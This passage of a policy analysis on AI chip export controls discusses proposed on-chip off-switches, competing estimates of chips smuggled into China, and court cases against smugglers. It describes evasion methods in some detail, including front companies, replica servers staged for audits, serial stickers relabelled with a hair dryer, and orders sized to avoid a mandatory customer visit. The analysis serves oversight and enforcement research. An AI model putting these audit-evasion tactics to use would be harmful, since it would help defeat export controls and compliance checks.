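The report lists diversion among the threats, because someone could remove flexHEG devices from a legitimate data centre and tamper with them in a secret one. Aarne and Petrie propose countering this with a registry of chips and data centres, supported by intelligence agencies that look for violations.

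### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

In September 2025, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as adding numbers or routing data. An enclosure or a single security module, by contrast, gives the attacker one thing to defeat.

Each block needs its own operating licence. The block generates a random number, and only a licence signed for that number adds to the block's allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's results become useless.

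The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Because the reseller's 800 chips would be unplugged for the journey, under Petrie's scheme they would reach China with no computing left, whereas the metered licence described earlier could leave them with a month's worth. Honest owners would need new licences after every power cut. Like other licensing schemes, this one would not stop a reseller whom nobody suspects.

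The main version of the block checks signatures with a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract. The attacker would have to alter the circuits instead, and the designers could place the security transistors right next to the ones that do useful work, so that a slip damages the chip. If each alteration succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of altering 1,000 blocks without a mistake is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 blocks, it is about 0.005%.

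This calculation fails if the blocks share a weakness. Ten thousand copies of a circuit with the same logical error offer no more protection than one. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some with different cryptography and some with none. An attacker could also bypass the blocks by stealing the key that signs the licences, which would unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie also suggests dividing control of that key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

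The main adversary in his threat model is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The more ambitious case is a state that attacks the chips openly. Unlocking 10,000 chips for $1 billion would cost $100,000 per chip, two and a half times the price CNAS assumed. The project would have to unlock 25,000 chips to bring the cost per chip down to that price.

Petrie calculates from published circuits that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Petrie reports no prototype, and nobody has shown that thousands of blocks can fit into a working AI chip without slowing it down, or tested whether a hostile team could disable them. Petrie also warns that faulty blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

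Designing new hardware takes years, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer, so smugglers would still find plenty of chips without off-switches for a long time.

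## 2025–2026: estimates of how many chips were diverted

A threat model needs an estimate of how many chips are diverted, because the number indicates what kind of adversary is diverting them. Scattered traders with a few dozen modules each could account for a few thousand chips a year. To divert 140,000 a year, smugglers would have to move the equivalent of 17,500 eight-chip servers, or 175 shipments as large as the reseller's in the earlier example. That probably takes an organised supply line with regular suppliers, freight companies and credit. Such an organisation could also pay for good forgeries, help from the seller's employees, and an attack that works on every chip.

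In a June 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Both had worked on the 2023 forecasts, which gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. The new median was about eleven times that number.

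### How CNAS reached 140,000

Grunewald and Fist had more evidence than in 2023. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and another worth $103 million. They estimated that three reported cases alone had earned smugglers more than twice BIS's entire 2024 export enforcement budget of $55 million.

They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled hardware, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives

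57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

This matches the total of around 100,000 H100s that the paper reports for December 2024. Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and used it mainly as evidence that a market existed.

The median comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy chips abroad and supply vendors in China. The simulation assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, and multiplies the two numbers. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips a year per vendor, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips a year.

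News reports suggested that each vendor sold an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the top of the range much higher because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Most of the 140,000-chip estimate therefore depends on how often such large deals happen, and reporters are more likely to hear about large deals than small ones.

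The second route is the bulk scheme from 2023, in which a real cloud company diverts part of its stock. The simulation has one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give roughly 60,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist put a 75% chance on the vendor route being the only major one in 2024, a 20% chance on both operating, and a 5% chance on the whole framework being wrong.

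### Epoch AI's two counts

In April 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a higher estimate for a longer period. *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total diverted through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, which Epoch measures in 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

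Epoch reasoned that every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimated the same flow from both ends.

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this total: servers that US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting, and chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the servers had reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. It then allowed for errors in the allegations and for undetected cases. Multiplying the central values roughly reproduces the calculation.

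| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Alleged in the 12 cases | 282,000 |
| Left after the midpoint allowance for the two largest cases | about 190,000 |
| Left if 80% of what remains is accurate | about 150,000 |
| Total if investigators have detected 80% of smuggling | about 190,000 |
| Total if they have detected 25% | about 610,000 |
| Total if they have detected 10% | about 1.5 million |

Epoch's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch chose a median of 25% partly because researchers estimate similar rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Epoch gives the top of its 90% range for the rate as 80%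 in the text but 60% in a footnote.

For the resale estimate, Epoch took CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales in 2024, and widened the range for the number of vendors in 2025. Assuming that all vendors' sales rise and fall together allows enormous totals, while assuming that they vary independently makes the range too narrow because high and low sales cancel out, so Epoch used a mixture of the two assumptions. It also guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters could discover, and scaled up the result to include the rest. The median was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

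The final step repeatedly draws a value from each side and averages the two, giving more weight to diversion. The combined range starts at 290,000, above the bottom of either side's own range. Averaging makes an estimate this much more precise only if the two sides' errors are independent. Some of the same deals appear on both sides, so the wider separate ranges may better reflect the uncertainty.

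### What share of China's computing power this is

Epoch describes its median estimate, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, as roughly a third of China's total computing power. It also says that the nearly 300,000 allegedly smuggled H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate gives a total of about 1.86 million, of which 35% is smuggled. Across Epoch's range of estimates, the smuggled share runs from 19% to 57%.

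CNAS's estimates of the smuggled share for 2024 were much lower, with medians of 6% of the computing power that China acquired for running models and 10% for training them. CNAS counted a large legal and domestic supply, including a million H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and up to 1.1 million Huawei processors made from parts that a Taiwanese factory had supplied. An error in the estimate of that supply would make the shares wrong even if the count of smuggled chips were right.

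Epoch leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips never enter China and the arrangement was generally legal when Epoch wrote. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in November 2026 that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's computing power. For the clusters capable of training the most advanced models, it put the rented share at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. That is nearly twice Epoch's median for smuggling, although it covers a later date. In April, ChinaTalk had put the overall rented share at more than a third, so these estimates are also uncertain.

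Chinese laboratories that can rent enough computing power abroad have less reason to smuggle chips. A threat model that counts only the chips inside China will understate how much export-controlled computing power these laboratories can use, and may overstate their need for smuggled chips.

### The same year and the same unit

Most of the difference between the headline medians of 140,000 and 660,000 comes from the periods they cover and the units they use, rather than from an almost fivefold growth in smuggling or a serious error in one of the estimates. Epoch broke its figures down by year and compared them with CNAS's and those in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which projected the 2024 figure into 2025.

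| Period and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

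Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is about 25% higher than CNAS's in chips and about 50% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were old A100s. From 2024 to 2025, Epoch's chip count rises by two-thirds while the computing power triples, because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips. More chips mean more crates for customs officers to notice, but the increase in computing power matters more for what a Chinese laboratory can do.

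This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three estimates were independent. Epoch took its vendor figures from CNAS, ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number for 2024, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, the error would carry over into the other two estimates.

### Double counting, unsold stock and false listings

A vendor may buy from another vendor before selling to a laboratory, and a reporter who interviews both could count the same chips twice. One seller can also run several online shops, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge. In their simulation, adding the two routes would count a chip twice if a cloud company diverted it and a vendor then sold it. Epoch avoids this problem by treating diversion and resale as two views of one flow. But if cases on its diversion list overlap, dividing by a 25% detection rate would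 multiply the error by four.

The listings show stock on one date, while CNAS's median is an estimate of the flow over a year. If vendors sell out every three months, a stock of 100,000 chips implies sales of 400,000 a year. But if ten vendors advertise the same 1,000 chips, which a wholesaler has offered to obtain, the real stock is a tenth of what the listings suggest. Unsold chips in a Shenzhen warehouse should be counted as smuggled, even though nobody is using them.

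Epoch's resale estimate is higher than its diversion estimate. Unsold stock should have the opposite effect, since those chips have left the legal supply chain without reaching a user. The resale estimate could be higher because vendors trade with each other, or because the detection rate is below 25%.

Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers in 2024, and its reporters had direct contact with 25 of them. If only those 25 had real chips, the middle sales rate in CNAS's simulation would give about 39,000 chips a year instead of 118,000. Counting advertised sellers probably also misses large sales, because a buyer who wants thousands of chips will negotiate directly with a supplier who doesn't need to advertise.

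Another weakness is that the missing chips in Epoch's largest cases aren't necessarily in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips. Removing that case from the rough calculation lowers the central diversion figure from about 610,000 to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites a news report in which two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If that is true and most of those chips aren't already on Epoch's list, the bottom of Epoch's range is too low.

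The estimates don't show whether the adversary is a large number of scattered small vendors or an organised supply line. CNAS thought small vendors were far more likely to be the main route in 2024, whereas bulk purchases dominate Epoch's list of cases. Both could be right, since a few bulk buyers could be supplying dozens of small vendors. In that case, closing one front company would reduce diversion more than closing ten online shops. Epoch acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the vendors' stock comes from large operations.

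### Nvidia's denials and the replies

For most of this period, Nvidia disputed that AI chips were being diverted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* recounts that Nvidia accused the AI company Anthropic of telling "tall tales" when it mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters.

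In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. According to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*, the report was based on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient. By Epoch's conversion, $1 billion would have bought about 24,000 chips.

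The three months followed a US decision in April to restrict the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy legally. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July. This fits the 2023 suggestion that a good legal supply limits smuggling, although Epoch considers it unclear whether black-market sales recovered after China itself restricted H20 imports.

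Nvidia's point about inefficiency is plausible, since buyers of smuggled servers can't expect the manufacturer to repair them. But this only means that buyers get less for their money, and they may have no better option. The evidence on prices is mixed. Press reports collected by Grunewald and Fist suggest smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, while Epoch thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

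Huang had also argued that the servers were too big to smuggle. Their size makes them hard to carry in a suitcase, but it doesn't stop anyone from shipping them as ordinary freight. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* contrasts his claim with a case in Taiwan, still before the courts, in which prosecutors allege that smugglers used forklifts and shipping containers to send 74 servers to China.

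Nvidia's lack of evidence tells us little in any case. Grunewald and Fist point out that the export rules give sellers a reason to avoid learning who finally owns their chips, and that BIS can't freely investigate inside China. A reporter can learn things there that Nvidia and BIS haven't. Steve Burke, editor of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, found people in mainland China who would discuss the trade on the record, as he explained in a ChinaTalk podcast that Lawfare carried.

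On 3 December 2026 Huang changed his position, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had never knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the smuggler was "our customers' customers' customer".

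Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his chip sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). After the hearing, Nvidia and its critics agreed that smuggling happened but still disagreed about how much there was and who had known.

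### Higher estimates in late 2026

The highest estimate with a stated basis comes from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. The firm did not publish a count of chips, but Tom's Hardware calculated in *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* that 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each.

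Those figures are based on the assumption that SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power. If it counted the power of whole servers, at roughly a megawatt for every 800 chips, the total would be about 1.2 million chips. Even that is more than twice Epoch's median of 466,000 chips through 2025, though some of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026.

The public part of the firm's evidence is trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is mainly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The ratio is a poor measure of volume because it would also be large if Taiwan's direct shipments were tiny. The customs code used for these figures also covers general-purpose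 servers, which need no licence.

Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate that such imports were worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. Legal sales could explain a small part of this. The United States has allowed H200 exports to China since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. These figures would not include servers that smugglers declare as tea or toys.

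Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from the firm's private data, which outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with trade records, has also mapped shipments through Southeast Asia, but its maps don't give a national total.

Southeast Asia's chip imports are another sign of the scale of diversion. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He considered the region a hub for smuggling, but its data centres also rent chips to Chinese customers, and import totals don't distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

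One higher estimate seems to be a mistake. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch with an estimate that about two million chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. The upper end of the range in Epoch's April report is about 1.1 million.

No US agency appears to have published an estimate. SemiAnalysis claims that the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale of diversion, but the department has not confirmed this publicly. The registry and random checks that CNAS proposed in 2023 would measure how many chips are missing. If 3% of registered chips were missing, 1,000 random checks would put the missing share between roughly 2% and 4%, a much narrower range than Epoch's, whose top is more than five times its bottom.

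## 2025–2026: what the smuggling cases show about methods and insiders

Court files are the best evidence of how smugglers obtain and move AI chips, though they are a poor way to count how many are missing. In 2023 researchers had to guess at the methods. Since then, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described several schemes in detail, Malaysian customs officers have seized two large shipments, and at least two defendants have pleaded guilty. Most of the details not covered by those pleas are allegations that no court has tested.

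Two cases from earlier in 2025 involved the usual locations. In February, Singapore charged three men with misleading a supplier about who would use its servers, which went from Singapore to Malaysia, according to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*. In August, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California over more than 20 shipments worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*. Several later cases were much larger, and some involved people who worked for the sellers.

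### Two front companies

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four US residents with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. Two are US citizens and two are Chinese nationals, according to *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Justice Department announcement republished by MCAC, a Maryland government centre. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes the front as a fake property company in Tampa. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one to export ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other to export 50 H200s.

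A property company is an odd customer for data-centre chips, and a careful seller would have asked why it wanted them. If the charges are right, the seller who should have asked was part of the scheme. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes one of the accused, Brian Raymond, as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips.

The sums were small, totaling about $3.89 million according to OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. That is about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s, close to their normal price in 2023, so the total probably excludes the goods that never arrived. In May 2026 the government was still seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

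Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston made public in December 2025, was about forty times as large. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina between October 2024 and May 2025 and lied on the shipping documents. The US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. Companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired more than $50 million for the purchases.

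The false papers described the cargo as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". That would be hard to disprove at a port, even for an officer who opened the box, because AI chips do come mounted on cards or modules. Financial checks would have been more revealing, since a seller who asked for Hao Global's accounts or traced the wire transfers might have found that the company could not have paid for the chips with its own money.

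The headline figure of $160 million probably overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Prosecutors said they had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and kept about $100 million more from leaving, but it is unclear how much of this is included in the $160 million. They described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Officers also arrested two people, in New York and Virginia, with alleged ties to the same Hong Kong logistics company.

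Both schemes resemble the method Grunewald and Aird outlined in 2023, in which each shell company would buy about 100 chips a year. But if the chips cost $40,000 each, Hsu's company alone handled, or tried to handle, about 4,000 in eight months.

### The Super Micro indictment

In the 2023 scenarios, a smuggler deceives the seller, but in March 2026 prosecutors in New York alleged that a seller's own executive had recruited the front company. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the executive, co-founded the server builder Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. The indictment also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment did not charge or name Super Micro, though the company confirmed that the three had worked with it.

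The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

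The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth to China. That is about $170 million a week, seven times the average for the two years. At $400,000 a server, the three weeks account for some 1,300 machines and the two years for more than 6,000, with about 50,000 chips. (An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is hard to square with the money.)

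Servers in that quantity would have drawn about 60 megawatts, so staff at Super Micro were bound to ask where the customer was running them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the company's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases, which suggested that the intermediary had enough data-centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

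The compliance team asked a good question, because BIS's 2025 list of signs of diversion includes doubts about a site's power and space, and a front company without a data centre should struggle to answer them. But a lease alone does not prove that a data centre exists, and the people vouching for this one allegedly included the company's own general manager in Taiwan.

### Replica servers and moved labels

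Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for audits, putting them where the intermediary was supposedly storing its purchases, while the actual servers were already in China. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports from the indictment that one auditor saw them only in photographs and videos that Sun sent him. The auditor was away from the site at the time, enjoying entertainment that the intermediary had paid for.

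The replicas were brought out again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. The two then packed the replicas into Super Micro's boxes.

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis write that the workers took those labels off real servers and put them on the replicas. The Justice Department says only that the two men removed labels from, and attached them to, boxes and replicas. Real labels would carry the serial numbers on the invoices, and copies could carry the same numbers, so checking the stickers against the sales records would find nothing wrong. To detect a replica, an inspector would have to switch the machine on and try to read the serial number from its electronics, which a replica can't supply.

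Replicas are also cheap compared with the diverted servers they stand in for. If one cost $2,000 to build, it would add half a percent to the price of a $400,000 server. A replica can be reused at later inspections, as some of these allegedly were, so its cost per inspection falls with each one.

Keeping the servers in storage should have aroused suspicion. AI servers lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a genuine customer who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them would want them running. Auditors who agree to inspect such servers in a warehouse have accepted an unlikely story and given up the easiest test, which is to check whether the machines work.

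According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the December inspection, but it isn't clear that they fooled anyone. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what the officer concluded or how investigators first learned of the scheme. A grand jury returned the indictment about three months later. The inspection may have exposed the scheme, or the government may already have been watching.

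### What the insiders contributed

The insiders allegedly weakened several checks at once, whereas an outsider could have rented the warehouse and built the replicas. Insiders could vouch for the customer, press for the release of held shipments, find out when an audit was coming and influence who carried it out. Harithas argued in 2024 that one tactic can undermine the check meant to catch another, but was thinking mainly of bribed officials and forged papers. A senior executive on the seller's side can have the same effect without bribing an official.

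He also has a different motive from the reseller in the earlier example, who profits from the markup. The US attorney said the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". A head of business development is supposed to increase sales, and $2.5 billion from one customer would look like success to colleagues who didn't know where the machines were going.

Super Micro's internal reviews did not find the scheme in time. In 2024 a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls. The dates in the court records suggest that the alleged smuggling was already under way (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Eleven transactions is a small sample, and a reviewer who relies on paperwork will miss smuggling if the documents are in order.

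A second review, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known, or that Super Micro had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The finding about sales could be accurate even if every allegation is true, because the buyer on the invoices was the intermediary. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules. Its chief executive has called the company a victim, though under BIS guidance one employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

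Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The court expects to sentence him in September 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The judge moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove anything about what Liaw knew or did.

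In Singapore, the Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### The Thai orders that failed

A week after the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors in Georgia announced charges against three men accused of trying something similar without an insider. Tommy Shad English ran an equipment distributor near Atlanta, Matthew Kelly a consulting business in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng an electronics company in Hong Kong. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how they allegedly used Thai companies as buyers in name only.

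In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, and certified that they were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million in January 2024. While discussing the coming compliance review by email, he asked the server maker to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The maker's staff noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried to order 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

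The men's messages, which prosecutors obtained, make the attempt look amateurish. When Kelly said that a competitor had a good website and published earnings reports, English replied that he had faked such things weeks before. Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned Chinese customers, and Zheng told him to remove every reference to China.

The server maker was probably Super Micro. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched a model number in the court papers to one of the company's servers. If so, employees there stopped a $170 million order because of two email addresses, and within months, according to the New York indictment, two of their colleagues were helping much larger orders get past the same compliance department. The cases also differed in that the Thai group was careless and the intermediary in the New York case apparently was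 not. Still, the comparison suggests that a co-founder's support could get orders past a compliance department that was able to catch an outsider.

In early 2024 an anonymous tipster emailed BIS screenshots of the correspondence about the Thai plan. Border officers seized Kelly's phone and laptop at Newark airport in February 2026, and the arrests followed in March, about two years after the tip. The case began with preliminary criminal complaints, which CRN wrongly calls an indictment, and prosecutors had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges.

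Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well". It worked in this case, but five months later prosecutors in Taiwan accused an Nvidia manager of letting servers through.

### Taiwan: a manager who could release the goods

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. One was a manager at Nvidia and two had worked for Super Micro. Prosecutors called the manager the "key figure", responsible for authorising the release of the chips, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

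The group allegedly got 74 servers into China, sending 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. At $400,000 per server, the 74 would be worth about $30 million. They would contain roughly 600 chips, which makes this a much smaller operation than the one in the New York indictment.

The order for the eight servers that went through Japan may have been sized to avoid a customer visit. According to the prosecutors' document, the seller's staff must visit any customer that orders more than eight high-end servers. An order of exactly eight would not have required a visit to the Japanese company, which some of the defendants had set up. The prosecutors may not have drawn that connection, and the number could be a coincidence. But a manager who approved sales would have known the limit and could have told the others how to stay within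 it. CNAS's proposal to exempt small purchases from random checks has the same weakness, and the Taiwanese charges suggest that insiders make such exemptions easier to exploit.

The 50 servers that went through Indonesia were well above the threshold for a visit, so either the visitor saw what the group wanted him to see, the group split the orders, or nobody enforced the rule. Prosecutors also allege fake websites and false information about customers. They are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of its two former employees.

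### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

In the Malaysian cases, customs officers found the goods first and have not yet publicly identified the people involved. On 5 June 2026, they opened a shipment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* gives the value as 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million. The shipping documents described the cargo as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop.

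On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth 49.5 million ringgit, or about $12 million. This time the papers listed them as "electronic components", according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Each October server was worth more than twice as much as each June server, so the October servers may have held newer chips.

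Customs officials attribute both shipments to one syndicate and link it to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit. The two published seizures add up to 102 million, so the other three were probably small, unless officials have understated the total. Officials say the servers were going from one Asian country to another but have named neither, so China is only an assumed destination. The police had reported no arrests as of 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*. A Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment was helping the investigators.

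The seizures depended on a change in Malaysian law. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export US-made AI chips or move them through the country, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Harithas had doubted that third countries would slow down their ports for the sake of an American policy. Malaysian officers can now look for violations of their own country's permit rule and act on the last leg of the journey, when the American seller can no longer track the chips.

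Officials have not said why they opened these particular boxes. A tip or intelligence from another government would explain their repeated success against one syndicate better than chance. If they had such help, the seizures are little evidence of how often routine airport screening would catch a false description.

### Earthmade and the freight companies that paid

In the most recent large US case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, mostly in 2023 and 2024, the early years of the controls. He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China.

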